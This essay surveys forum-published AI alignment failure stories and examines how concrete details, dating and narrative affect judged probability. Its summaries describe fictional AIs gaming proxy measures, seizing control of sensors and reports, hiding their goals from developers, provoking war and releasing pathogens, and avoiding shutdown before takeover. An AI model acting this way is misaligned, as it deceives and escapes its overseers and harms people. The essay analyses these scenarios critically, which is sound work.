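# Narrative conventions of AI alignment failure stories written on forums

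## The stories and where they were published

An AI alignment failure story is a short piece of fiction about AI systems escaping human control, written to make an argument about risk concrete. Since about 2019, researchers have posted such stories on three connected discussion sites: LessWrong, where people write about reasoning and artificial intelligence; the AI Alignment Forum, its more technical sister site; and the EA Forum, the main forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The stories have a reputation for being alike, with dated headings that lead from the present to disaster, a company with a made-up name that builds the dangerous system, office life that goes on as usual, numbers that look fine, and an ending that is sudden or unclear. Such features are conventions because they recur across stories even though an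 author could leave them out.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what the people who build and use it intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. This can happen by accident because developers train a modern system rather than writing its goals into it line by line. They set it tasks, score the results, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the scoring can't distinguish good results from results that only look good, training favours both equally. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a long scenario about a fictional AI company, uses honesty as its example. The company can check whether its model is honest on well-defined technical tasks, but elsewhere it ends up rewarding whatever sounds honest. A model called Agent-4 comes out of training with goals that differ from those in the company's written specification.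 The scenario compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who wants profit and complies with regulations only as far as he must. A misaligned system can therefore be useful and profitable for a long time, which gives the stories time to develop a plot.

### Publishing on a forum

An established user of these sites can post a text the day it is finished, without the approval of an editor or referee that publishing fiction or research usually requires. Readers vote on the text and argue with it in public comments, and the author can change it at any time.

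Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a fictional history of the years 2022 to 2026, contains two corrections from this process, each about a single fact. The day after posting it, he inserted a note with figures for China's chatbot market, which already had 10 million active users. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, objected that he had probably exaggerated how many Americans get their news from social media, since many people over 40 rely on television, radio and print. He added her objection in brackets and left his own sentence unchanged. His later comment mentioning swarms of solar collectors around the sun by about 2029 set off a long dispute over thermodynamics, and one of the disputed paper's authors joined in to defend it. Commenters can correct a market figure much more easily than they can settle whether a whole course of events is likely.

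### The stories up to April 2021

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, posted *What failure looks like* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on 17 March 2019. He began with the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise, which he thought was probably wrong, and offered two alternatives. In the first, institutions get better at hitting targets they can measure, such as a low rate of reported crime, but lose control of what the targets stood for. Reported crime is a proxy measure, which people use to judge something they cannot observe directly, in this case the actual amount of crime. In the second, AI systems that seek influence make themselves useful until a shock, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, gives them a reason to stop.

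The text is closer to an essay than a story. It has hardly any characters, no dates and no named companies. Towards the end, Christiano wrote, "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." LessWrong's moderators curated the post, meaning they selected it for wider attention, and readers left 55 comments.

Two posts in the spring of 2021 had much more narrative. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) told a story called the Production Web, in which automated companies come to trade mainly with one another and leave people behind. "Multipolar" means that several powerful actors have advanced AI, rather than one. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, wrote three versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, and in the last one the banks automate themselves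 to keep up. In the later versions he put additions in bold and struck out what he had removed, to show how much can change while the ending stays the same. This supported his argument about "robust agent-agnostic processes", which are courses of events that tend to continue whichever actors carry out the steps. He classed these versions as slow takeoffs, takeoff being the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it.

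Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* in April 2021, after Critch's post reminded him of a story he had written some months before. "Outer" refers to a distinction that alignment researchers make. Outer alignment concerns whether the goal people train a system towards is the right one, and inner alignment concerns whether the system really adopts that goal. In Christiano's story, the systems do adopt their goal, which is to make things look good to human judges, and they end up controlling the sensors and reports the judges rely on.

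Christiano described the story as the most recent in a long series of gradually improving ones, and credited a broader community with refining them. The writers knew each other's work and borrowed from it, so a resemblance between two of these stories is weak evidence that two people reached the same view independently.

### The AI Vignettes Project

A few months later, some of the same people tried to make refining the stories a routine. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, invited readers to an online event on 25 and 26 June 2021, which he organised with Grace after a small trial day earlier in the year. Participants would write vignettes, which are brief, plausible future histories offered for criticism and revision, then read each other's and criticise the implausible parts. One of his sample objections was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Participants did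 not need literary skill or creativity. They did not need realistic views about the future either, since the aim was to write down whatever views they had and improve them. People who preferred not to write could come and criticise.

The workshop was part of a larger effort at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) lists five purposes. The main one is to check that abstract views about the future have at least one plausible concrete version, especially views in which humanity dies out or comes through safely. The others are to sharpen people's intuitions, notice themes that recur across stories, reduce bias in thinking about the future by filling in the range of possibilities, and keep a collection for others to use. The project therefore welcomed stories about safe futures as much as stories about catastrophes.

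An author writes a draft, asks for comments on its realism and revises it, repeating the last two steps until the objections about realism subside. By October 2021 the group had run two small workshops. The procedure is good at removing blunders, because someone in the group is likely to know how a government or a chip factory behaves. It is weaker as a test of whether a story is likely. Objections may subside because the draft has become more accurate or because it now matches what the group already believed, and an author cannot easily tell which. AI Impacts also stated that the drafts did not follow a systematic method for selecting scenarios without bias, which limits how much the collection could reduce bias.

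### The stories from August 2021 onwards

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for the workshop and posted it on LessWrong on 6 August 2021. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research organisation where he then worked, lists the story among its research, and a copy on the EA Forum has the subtitle "Daniel's median future". He thought Christiano's stories came close to what was needed but wanted more detail, and complained that they gave no dates, durations or numbers. His own story has a heading for each year, and each year's events follow from those of the year before. It also names real companies, including OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind in the opening lines.

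"What 2026 Looks Like" stops before people lose control of anything. In its last published year, chatbots talk fluently about their feelings and nobody can establish whether they mean it. Kokotajlo explained in a later comment that AI takeover happened in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that he had found that part difficult to write. Without the comment, a reader could take the story for a forecast of a strange but survivable decade, and he suspected that many had.

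*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Gwern, 2022), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, describes a catastrophe that unfolds over about a month. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts a routine training run and goes out to the bars. The model reads about a fictional AI named Clippy that makes paperclips without limit, begins to suspect that it may be Clippy, and acts as Clippy would. The story is full of jokes and references to real research.

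Gwern first posted the story as a reply in a discussion thread, then put it on a personal website with a link from LessWrong, and has kept revising it. The copies now differ, so anyone who quotes the story has to say which one they are using. In the LessWrong copy, some of the researcher's old runs show "anomalously high performance values". The website now has "anomalously high gain of function" instead, which borrows a term from the debate over dangerous virus research.

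Stories with dated timelines returned in 2025. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, begins in early 2025 and covers roughly two years. In it, a model called U3 automates research at its parent company while hiding its own goals. It provokes a war between major powers with fabricated intelligence, releases engineered pathogens, and finally confines the few survivors.

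*AI 2027* is the most elaborate of the texts. Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of companies and governments. The workshop had told its participants not to worry about literary merit, but for *AI 2027* Alexander rewrote the material in what the team called an engaging style, and they credited him with the fun parts. The team published it in April 2025 on a dedicated website with charts, and posted it to LessWrong on 3 April. A user named Manuel cross-posted it to the EA Forum on 11 April with Kokotajlo's permission. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, opened with the 2021 story and how much of it had come true, so many readers came to the new scenario with the old one offered as a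 reason to take it seriously.

### Which conventions appear in which texts

The table below is based on a reading of seven prominent texts, not a systematic study of the genre. Clymer's row is based on the story's abstract, and a dash marks what the abstract doesn't specify. The table shows that the form varies but not how common each convention is, because dozens of lesser-known vignettes could change the proportions.

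| Text | Dates | Company naming | Business detail | Misleading measurements | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* | None | None named | Profits, shares and advisers, in general terms | Central: profit, reported crime, life satisfaction | Two: a slow "whimper" and a sudden "bang" |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | None | Unnamed, apart from Amazon in passing | Auditors, investment advisers, a false Q4 report | Central: nearly every sensor and report | Sudden collapse; people are dead or powerless |
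| *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* | "Someday" | Unnamed | Management software, retirement packages, boards | Partial: cheap goods make harm hard to prove | Slow loss of resources, then extinction |
| *What 2026 looks like* | Years, 2022 to 2026 | Real | Training costs, chip supply, a toothpaste order | Partial: a chatbot stalls to lengthen conversations | Stops before the outcome |
| *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* | Elapsed time, in "A.D. 20XX" | Invented (MoogleBook), with real names in passing | Peer review, a weekly day in the office | Yes: training logs show only a small bump | Missile launch, empty headings, "The End?" |
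| Clymer | Early 2025, then about two years | — | — | Partial: the model appears cooperative | A few survivors in confinement |
| *AI 2027* | Parts of years, then months | Invented (OpenBrain, DeepCent), with real names alongside | Revenue, job market, a burrito order | Yes: honesty results with two readings | Two branches: people keep control or lose it |

The early stories mostly lack the calendar dates the genre is known for. Christiano and Critch give no dates, and Gwern's headings give the time since a training run began but not the year. Only Kokotajlo's 2021 story, Clymer's story and *AI 2027* use calendar dates, and Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote all of these except Clymer's. Invented names for the leading company are also rarer than one might expect, though they have since become more common. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up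 to *AI 2027*, gives OpenBrain two more fictional rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs.

Nearly all the stories include business detail, but the amount varies widely. Critch mentions retirement packages in a few words in brackets, while *AI 2027* has a panel of figures for revenue, computing costs and electricity. The stories differ most in their endings. Critch describes how humanity dies, Kokotajlo's story stops before the disaster, and *AI 2027* lets readers choose a branch.

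Misleading measurements come closest to appearing in every story, but they are also the hardest feature to call a convention. In both of Christiano's texts, the gap between a measure and what it stands for is the argument itself, and he would have had no story without it. Gwern's story would still work without misleading measurements, because the small bump in the training logs comes at three in the morning, when nobody is looking at them.

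## How to tell a clarifying detail from one that only sounds plausible

An author who turns an argument into a story has to add details the argument doesn't contain, such as a year, a company name or a burrito order. Some details help readers understand the argument and find fault with it. Others only make the story feel real, and it isn't always obvious which is which.

### Two functions and three tests

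A clarifying detail lets the reader identify, check or dispute a specific claim that would otherwise stay vague. A detail that only sounds plausible makes the story feel more likely without giving the reader anything more to check or any further reason to believe it.

A story usually contains several claims, so the same detail can clarify one and only make another sound plausible. Suppose AI systems in a story take over company accounts in 2029 and ruin the owners in 2030. The year 2029 clarifies the claim about the takeover, because anyone can check that year whether it has happened. The date may also make the owners' ruin feel more like recorded history, although it gives no reason to expect it.

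Three tests help to tell the functions apart. For deletion, take the detail out and see whether the argument loses a step. For substitution, put a similar detail in its place and see whether the outcome changes. For checking, consider whether events, or someone who knows the subject, could show the detail to be wrong. Here is an invented story to try them on:

> In March 2031, a delivery company called Corvane put an AI system in charge of its warehouses and trained it to reduce the number of reported accidents. Deleting reports was easier than preventing accidents, so the system deleted them. The number fell to zero, and the managers celebrated with a lemon cake. By the time an inspector came in June, the system had taken over the door locks and the backup servers, and nobody could shut it down.

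The argument behind the story is that people who train an AI system on a measure it can falsify may lose control of it before they notice anything wrong.

| Detail | Deletion: does the argument lose a step? | Substitution: does the outcome change? | Checking: could anyone show it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported accidents | Yes | Yes, if hospitals count the injuries instead | Yes, a warehouse safety expert |
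| March 2031 | No | No, if the new date is close | Yes, anyone who waits |
| The name Corvane | No | No | No |
| Lemon cake | No | No | No |
| Door locks and backup servers | Yes | Yes, if the system only gets into the canteen till | Yes, a security engineer |

The reported accidents are a causal detail, meaning that changing them would alter what happens next. If Corvane had used hospital records, the system could not have deleted them and the plot would have stopped in the second sentence. An expert might object that insurers keep their own accident records, and the author would then have to revise the story. The lemon cake is a colour detail, which an author can change without affecting events. But the celebration itself matters because it shows that the managers trusted the number. Suspicious managers would have gone to look at the warehouse. It helps to apply the tests to the smallest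 piece of the story that an author could change separately.

The tests give different results for the date. It adds a claim about timing that events can refute, but the argument about falsified measures works just as well in 2034. It doesn't work in 1931, so the substitute has to be reasonably close. Unlike the date, the length of the gap between March and June is a causal detail, because if an inspector came every week, somebody would probably notice the missing reports before the system gained control of the locks.

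The locks and servers pass every test, but they are the weakest part of the story. A security engineer would want to know how a warehouse system got into the backup servers and why nobody cut the power, and the story doesn't explain either. The engineer would have less to dispute if the author had written only that the system became impossible to stop. The story only names some equipment, but less critical readers may come away feeling that it has explained the takeover.

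Authors can run the tests on their own work. Critch in effect ran the substitution test when he rewrote his Production Web story and kept the ending. None of the tests can measure how likely a story feels, since that depends on the reader. Psychologists have studied this feeling in experiments, often by comparing people's judgements with a basic rule of probability.

### The conjunction rule

A conjunction is a statement that two or more things are all true. The conjunction rule is

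P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

or, in words, the probability that A and B both happen is never higher than the probability that A happens. The reason is that every future containing both A and B is also a future containing A. It makes no difference whether A and B influence each other. To work out the probability of both, multiply:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B if A happens. Since that can't be more than 1, adding B either lowers the total or, if B is certain to accompany A, leaves it alone.

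Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a delivery company loses control of an AI system. If one in five such cases involves falsified accident reports, the chance of losing control in that way is 1%. If one in ten of those cases begins in 2031, the chance of that version is 0.1%, and if the managers have cake in half of those, adding the cake lowers it to 0.05%. The chance that the company loses control in some way is still 5%. A dated story in which each year depends on the one before becomes less likely with each added year for the same reason.

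The rule only compares a statement with a longer version of the same statement. A detailed story can still be more probable than a vague one about something else, just as a long list of things that happen every morning is more probable than the sun exploding. The most probable statement is also not always the most useful. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) gives the example of an inflation forecast. A range of 6% to 9% may be more useful to the person who receives it than a range of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Adding a detail makes a story less probable, but it can also make the story more informative.

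### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

Under the conjunction rule, two events together can't be more likely than either one alone, but people often break this rule without noticing. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some time in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland in the same year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. (Both averages are geometric means, which are less affected by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.)

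The pattern was similar among 245 students in Canada. Those asked about a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people put its probability at 2.2% on average. Those asked about an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood averaged 3.1%.

In both cases the added detail was a cause, and the causal link seems to account for much of the error. In another problem, 58% of students thought that a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and to have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman asked instead about two different men, one over 55 and the other with a heart attack, the share who made the mistake fell to 29%.

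Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students ranked, by likelihood, the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a smuggling conviction. Among students whose list included his having killed an employee, 23% ranked this above his being a drug addict. Among those whose list said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a cause or motive tends to raise the judged probability of an event when it explains the event reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have come to mind immediately.

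Causal details can mislead as well as clarify. Corvane's deleted reports fit all of those conditions. They are the most useful detail in the story, but they are also the kind that led people in these experiments to overestimate the probability of a conjunction. Colour details can have an effect too, when they match what people expect of a person or place. When Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda as a former student activist, most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Almost nobody thought so without the description. An office cake may make a story more believable in a similar way, though Tversky and Kahneman tested nothing quite like it.

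Some psychologists think the mistake comes more from the wording of the questions than from human judgement. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins recounts Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such errors disappear when the questions are about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support this. When they asked what percentage of men in the health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100, only 25% did, and the share dropped to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Readers of a failure story can use frequencies too, because it is easier to think clearly about how many of 100 companies that lost control of a warehouse system had deleted accident reports than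 about how likely the Corvane story is.

The Istanbul result in particular is open to another objection, because nobody there saw both statements and so no single forecaster broke the rule. Nick Tarleton, commenting on a LessWrong post about the experiment, pointed out that an invasion of Poland might be the only likely cause of a diplomatic break, and that people might not think of it until someone mentioned it. The forecasters who read about Poland could then reasonably have given a higher figure than those who hadn't thought of it. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018) also connects the effect with learning. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't establish whether 0.14% was too low or 0.47% too high.

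It can be reasonable to become more worried after reading a failure story. If its details describe a route to disaster that the reader had never considered, that is a reason to raise their estimate of the risk. A livelier account of a route they already knew about is not.

### Yudkowsky's advice to readers

Writers and readers of failure stories had access to these ideas well before 2019. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, wrote two short essays in 2007 that apply them to stories about the future. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky (2007) retold the Istanbul experiment and considered what the forecasters could have done better, given that none of them knew about the comparison. He thought the word "and" should have alarmed them, and that they should have cut their estimates by a factor of at least four. The published averages differ by a factor of about 3.4. Cutting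 the higher average by that factor would just make the two equal, which would be right only if an invasion of Poland were the sole way relations could break down.

He also proposed measuring a scenario's absurdity in bits, counting one bit for each halving of a claim's probability and adding up the bits for all the claims. In one of his examples, President Reagan is as likely as not to cut support to local governments (1 bit) and quite unlikely to support unwed mothers (4 bits, or 1 in 16). Both together come to 5 bits, or 1 in 32. People tend to average the two instead, so the believable claim makes the unbelievable one seem more likely. Readers may make the same mistake when a failure story mixes well-researched passages on chip supply with a guess about what a misaligned system would do.

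Yudkowsky's practical advice was to take each detail separately and ask, "How do we know this detail?" He imagined someone describing a slide into nanotechnological war that begins when China refuses to abide by an arms control agreement, and asked how the person could know that it would be China. Another country would probably do just as well, so the detail fails the substitution test. He also warned against treating evidence for one part of a story as evidence for all of it. He had met someone who accepted a theory that universes reproduce through black holes that advanced civilisations manufacture. This person took any support for the idea that universes reproduce as support for the civilisations' role too.

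A month later, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky discussed people who bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* whenever someone mentions advanced AI. They treat the films like historical cases, even though they don't believe the films are true. He caught himself doing this too. When someone cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain-computer interfaces, he replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that Vinge had made the character up.

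He traced part of the problem to the story form itself. A character can be ignorant, but the author can't write "I don't know" and has to choose one course of events, down to the colour of somebody's earrings. An analyst can instead spread probability over several possibilities. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked out one very specific possibility without the evidence to justify it, and may never consider the alternatives.

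Yudkowsky was writing about entertainment, and forum authors usually try much harder to be realistic, but they still have to choose which outcomes to describe. *AI 2027* has two endings, while most stories have one, but it leaves out nearly everything else that could happen.

### What imagining and reading do to belief

Several experiments suggest that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they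 didn't predict a better record of wins and losses. Students who also had to explain the imagined event gave the same answers as those who only imagined it.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found something similar in 1982 with events in people's own lives. Participants who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, believed more strongly afterwards that it could happen to them. Imagining the event also affected whether they complied with a later request.

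*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Koehler's review of such studies, proposes that people who imagine or explain something temporarily assume it is true and then see how well it fits what they know. Meanwhile they neglect the alternatives, and some of the extra confidence remains afterwards. If he is right, the effect may be strongest for the people who write the stories, because they spend weeks treating a single future as true. The participants in Kokotajlo's vignettes workshop did this on purpose, but they also read each other's stories, which showed them at least some alternatives.

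*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) reports four experiments on how American students read finished stories. Green and Brock use "transportation" to mean being absorbed in a story, and they measured it with a questionnaire on attention, emotion and mental images. In the first three experiments, the students read a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall, then answered questions that included how often stabbings happen.

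The more absorbed readers thought stabbings were more common than the less absorbed readers did. In the first experiment, with 97 students, the two groups averaged 11.35 and 10.26 on an index that combined two questions with eight options each. In the third, with 274 students, the averages were 11.56 and 10.78. These gaps are modest, at about 0.4 and 0.3 of a standard deviation. None of the three experiments had a group who read nothing, so the gaps show only how the two kinds of reader differed, not how much the story changed anyone's estimate.

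Green and Brock also tested whether people who already feared violence found the story more absorbing. They had recorded the views of 50 other students weeks earlier, and those views did not predict absorption. In the fourth experiment, with 258 students, they used reading instructions to make some readers less absorbed, and those readers' beliefs were less in line with the story. This is better evidence that absorption causes the change. However, this experiment used a different story, about a starving boy and his dog on an iceberg, and the beliefs concerned loyalty and friendship rather than how likely anything was.

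Their second experiment bears directly on the checking test. In it, 69 students went back through the stabbing story and circled any "false notes", meaning passages that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed readers circled about 4 on average, and the less absorbed about 10.5. Absorption may have made readers miss mistakes, or noticing mistakes may have kept them from becoming absorbed. Still, the result is a reason for caution about well-written failure stories. Alexander's lively rewriting of *AI 2027* may have led readers to find fewer faults in it.

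Labelling a story as fiction seems to do little to stop readers from being persuaded by it. Green and Brock told some students that the stabbing story was a newspaper report and others that it was a short story, but the label made little consistent difference to their beliefs. About a third of the students in the first three experiments could not correctly say afterwards which they had read. In the fourth, students had to confirm the label before they started, and it still generally made no difference. Appel and Mara (2013) list several other studies with the same outcome, which researchers have attributed to a general habit of ignoring information that comes with a story. Chung, Garst and colleagues (2006), in *Fact Versus Fiction Labeling*, found that 392 students examined a speech more critically when they believed it to be real, but were no more or less persuaded by it. A "not a prediction"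 notice at the top of a failure story may therefore do less to keep readers from believing it than the writer hopes.

It is hard to say how much of this carries over to the forums. The students read about a stabbing or pictured an election because a researcher asked them to. LessWrong readers choose what they read, often know a good deal about AI, and can see comments from people looking for mistakes. These differences probably weaken the effect, but the Istanbul forecasters showed it despite being experts.

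### A story as one example of a general claim

Authors of failure stories have a good reply to the conjunction rule. A commenter called Richard gave a version of it underneath Yudkowsky's essay. Most detailed scenarios, he wrote, are meant to convey that "something like this will happen", and many people find a specific example easier to follow than an abstract warning. *Frankenstein* has practically no chance of coming true as written, yet it makes the danger of reckless experiments easy to grasp. Spelled out, the reply has four premises:

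1. The author is arguing for a general claim, such as that people can lose control of an AI system trained on a measure it can falsify.
2. The story is an instance of the claim, so if the story happened, the claim would be true.
3. The claim could also come true in other ways, so it is at least as probable as the story and may be much more probable.
4. The author offers the story to show what the claim means and that it is consistent, and doesn't use it to estimate a probability.

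If all four hold, the low probability of the whole story is no objection to the claim.

The first premise holds only if the author states the general claim somewhere, as Christiano did in his 2019 post. If the author publishes only the story, readers have to work out the claim themselves and may arrive at different ones.

Expert criticism is most useful for checking whether the story is really an example of the claim. If anyone at Corvane could have cut the power, the story isn't an example of people losing control, even if it reads well.

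The third premise follows from the conjunction rule, because removing details from a claim cannot make it less likely. In the made-up numbers, the Corvane story had a probability of 0.05%, and losing control in any way had a probability of 5%. A short definition on the Alignment Forum, also called *Burdensome Details*, explains that an author needs evidence for every added detail, but that details the author makes no claim about "can be summed over". Writing "one day" instead of "March 2031", for example, covers every possible date. But the 5% was an assumption, and nothing in the story supports it. The reply removes an objection to the general claim without making the claim any more likely.

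Under the fourth premise, the author aims only to give a consistent example, which is a modest aim, since even winning the lottery twice is consistent. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but thought them highly misleading as the main way of judging probability. People who rely on scenarios overestimate the chance of outcomes that need a series of likely steps to go right, and underestimate the chance of outcomes that can happen in many separate, individually unlikely ways. Stories about AI could lead to either error. They tend to make a takeover plan with a dozen steps look too likely. But if control could fail in any of a hundred small ways, no single story would convey the full danger, and people who judged it by stories would worry too little.

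The reply fails once somebody treats the whole story as a forecast. Richard himself warned that some people would mistake the fictional details for the substance of the claim, as a reader does when quoting a story's date or sequence of events as what researchers expect to happen.

Authors can take credit for the details that come true and call the others illustrations, but if the correct details count as evidence of good judgement, the incorrect ones have to count against it. Incorrect details in Kokotajlo's 2021 story can't be fully excused as illustrations, because the subtitle "Daniel's median future" presents the story as something close to his real expectations.

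An author can also end up making a forecast by giving advice that depends on a detail. If Corvane's author tells a regulator to act before March 2031, the date becomes part of the claim, and the regulator is entitled to ask how the author knows it.

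## Telling the story year by year

The habit of dating each step owes a lot to a method Kokotajlo described in the preface to *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, then one of 2023, and so on up to 2026, assuming each time that everything in the earlier years had happened. Statisticians call this assumption conditioning. The 2023 history therefore describes what would probably happen after the invented 2022, which may be quite different from what will happen in the real 2023.

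If millions of teenagers start confiding in a chatbot in a story's version of 2022, the 2023 entry has to cover their parents and schools, even if the author would rather move on to chip factories.

### Working forwards

Kokotajlo worked in this order because he thought most authors do the opposite, choosing an ending and then arranging events to reach it. Real events don't lead toward a chosen ending. In the Corvane story, for example, the inspector comes in June because an April visit would have spoiled the ending. An author who needs a catastrophe can nearly always find a series of mistakes that produces one, and readers can't tell from the finished story how hard the author had to look.

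An author who works forwards at least finds out where the story is weak. Kokotajlo had to keep asking himself what would really happen next, which made it "painfully obvious" how little he knew about the future. At many points he settled for a development that seemed implausible, because he couldn't think of a better one and needed to move on.

The method reduces the influence of a chosen ending but doesn't remove it. Kokotajlo meant to continue until the story reached a singularity (a runaway acceleration of technology), extinction, utopia or something similar, so he already expected an ending on that scale. Someone who expected AI to matter about as much as smartphones could follow the same steps and reach 2040 without any such event.

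He also wanted the numbers that Christiano's stories lacked. He quoted a request from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, for a story that states world GDP in every year until AI progress explodes. Shlegeris said he didn't know how to write even one consistent, plausible version, except for a ridiculously fast takeoff. The request is demanding because GDP measures the value of everything an economy produces in a year, so the author has to make separate claims about the economy consistent with each other. If robots take over most factory work in 2031 and GDP grows by only 3%, the author has to explain why the robots add so little to output.

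Specific figures let readers spot errors that a phrase like "rapid growth" would hide. A reader noticed a footnote in *AI 2040*, a later scenario from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, in which world GDP grows by roughly "200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. That would multiply GDP by a 1 followed by 200 zeros. The team presumably meant 200-fold growth, since the footnote goes on to give a 200-fold rise in personal wealth. Even that comes to about 70% a year for ten years, which a reader can compare with the fastest growth on record.

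### What dates settle

A story without dates can still put its events in order. Christiano moves his 2021 story along with phrases such as "at this point", and Critch sets his events "someday", so readers learn the order of events but not whether a step takes a week or a decade. Christiano did guess at the timing, 3 to 30 years, but only after the story. The two ends of that range imply very different failures by governments. Officials who fail to act for three years, a period with at most one US presidential election, may just be slow. Thirty years would include seven or eight elections, so the author would need to explain why one administration after another did nothing.

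Gwern's headings give elapsed time, so they specify only how fast events happen. A reader can object that no model could do so much in a month, but Gwern doesn't also have to defend a particular year.

Calendar dates let readers compare the pace of AI progress with the pace of other things, such as passing a law. In the branch of *AI 2027* where the race continues, AI matches the best human coders in March 2027 and the best AI researchers in August. In October, a whistleblower tells the *New York Times* that an AI called Agent-4 may be working against its makers. By December, AI is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In the two months between, Congress gets no further than issuing subpoenas, while a small committee of company and government representatives decides whether to slow down. The dates give readers specific claims to dispute, such as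 whether Congress could pass an emergency law in two months.

The order of events matters too. Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model, before OpenBrain's security is good enough to stop them. Largely because of the theft, the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind in the autumn, so the committee fears that a pause would hand China the lead. If OpenBrain had improved its security first, a pause would have been less likely to do that.

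Dates can also make readers notice a long gap between events. On episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety, the host Daniel Filan asked Lifland why the AIs become superintelligent at the end of 2027 but wait until 2030 to take over. Lifland replied that they first want robots, factories and power plants that can run without people. He thought people had already lost any real chance of changing the outcome by the end of 2027, so the AIs had little to lose by waiting. He added that the team had no strong view about the exact length of the wait.

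### The probability of the whole story

A story that covers five years, as Kokotajlo's does, needs five continuations to go right. Suppose, for illustration, that each year has a 40% chance of being roughly right if the years before it were. The chance that the story is still on course is 40% after one year, 16% after two, 6.4% after three and 2.6% after four. After five it is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.01

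or about 1%. For the whole story to have an even chance, each year would need a probability of about 87%, which is a lot to ask of any forecast about a fast-moving technology.

The individual claims in the story can still be likely, because they can come true in other ways. Take the claim that some government restricts exports of AI chips by 2026. Suppose it is certain if the story comes true, and has a 70% chance if the story doesn't. Its overall probability is

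(0.01 × 1) + (0.99 × 0.7) ≈ 0.70

The story contributes only one percentage point of that. Whether to expect export restrictions therefore depends mostly on how many different futures contain them, and very little on the chance that this particular history comes true.

Some claims in a story depend heavily on earlier ones. If chatbots become persuasive in 2024 and governments react in 2025, the second claim depends on the first. It makes sense to be more confident in claims that would hold even if earlier ones were wrong, such as a steady rise in the cost of training.

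Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story. He asked anyone who later treated this as evidence of poor judgement to produce their own story from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. That is a fair way to compare two forecasters who both wrote such stories, but it is too strict a test for critics, because someone who said in 2021 that nobody could foresee AI in such detail would have made a reasonable claim without writing a story.

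In practice, the chance of error also changes from year to year. The *AI 2027* team considered its forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because until then it could extend existing trends in computing power and test scores. In the scenario, AI starts to speed up its own development in 2027, and the team thought actual progress that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. The story from 2027 onward, which attracted the most attention, therefore has the weakest support.

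A single step can be less likely than the 40% in the example. The team had to decide what its misaligned AIs would want, and chose things useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge and influence. Lifland recalled giving that specific hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. But the plot would be much the same with many other goals, as long as they gave the AIs a reason to avoid being shut down.

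### How the team drafted *AI 2027*

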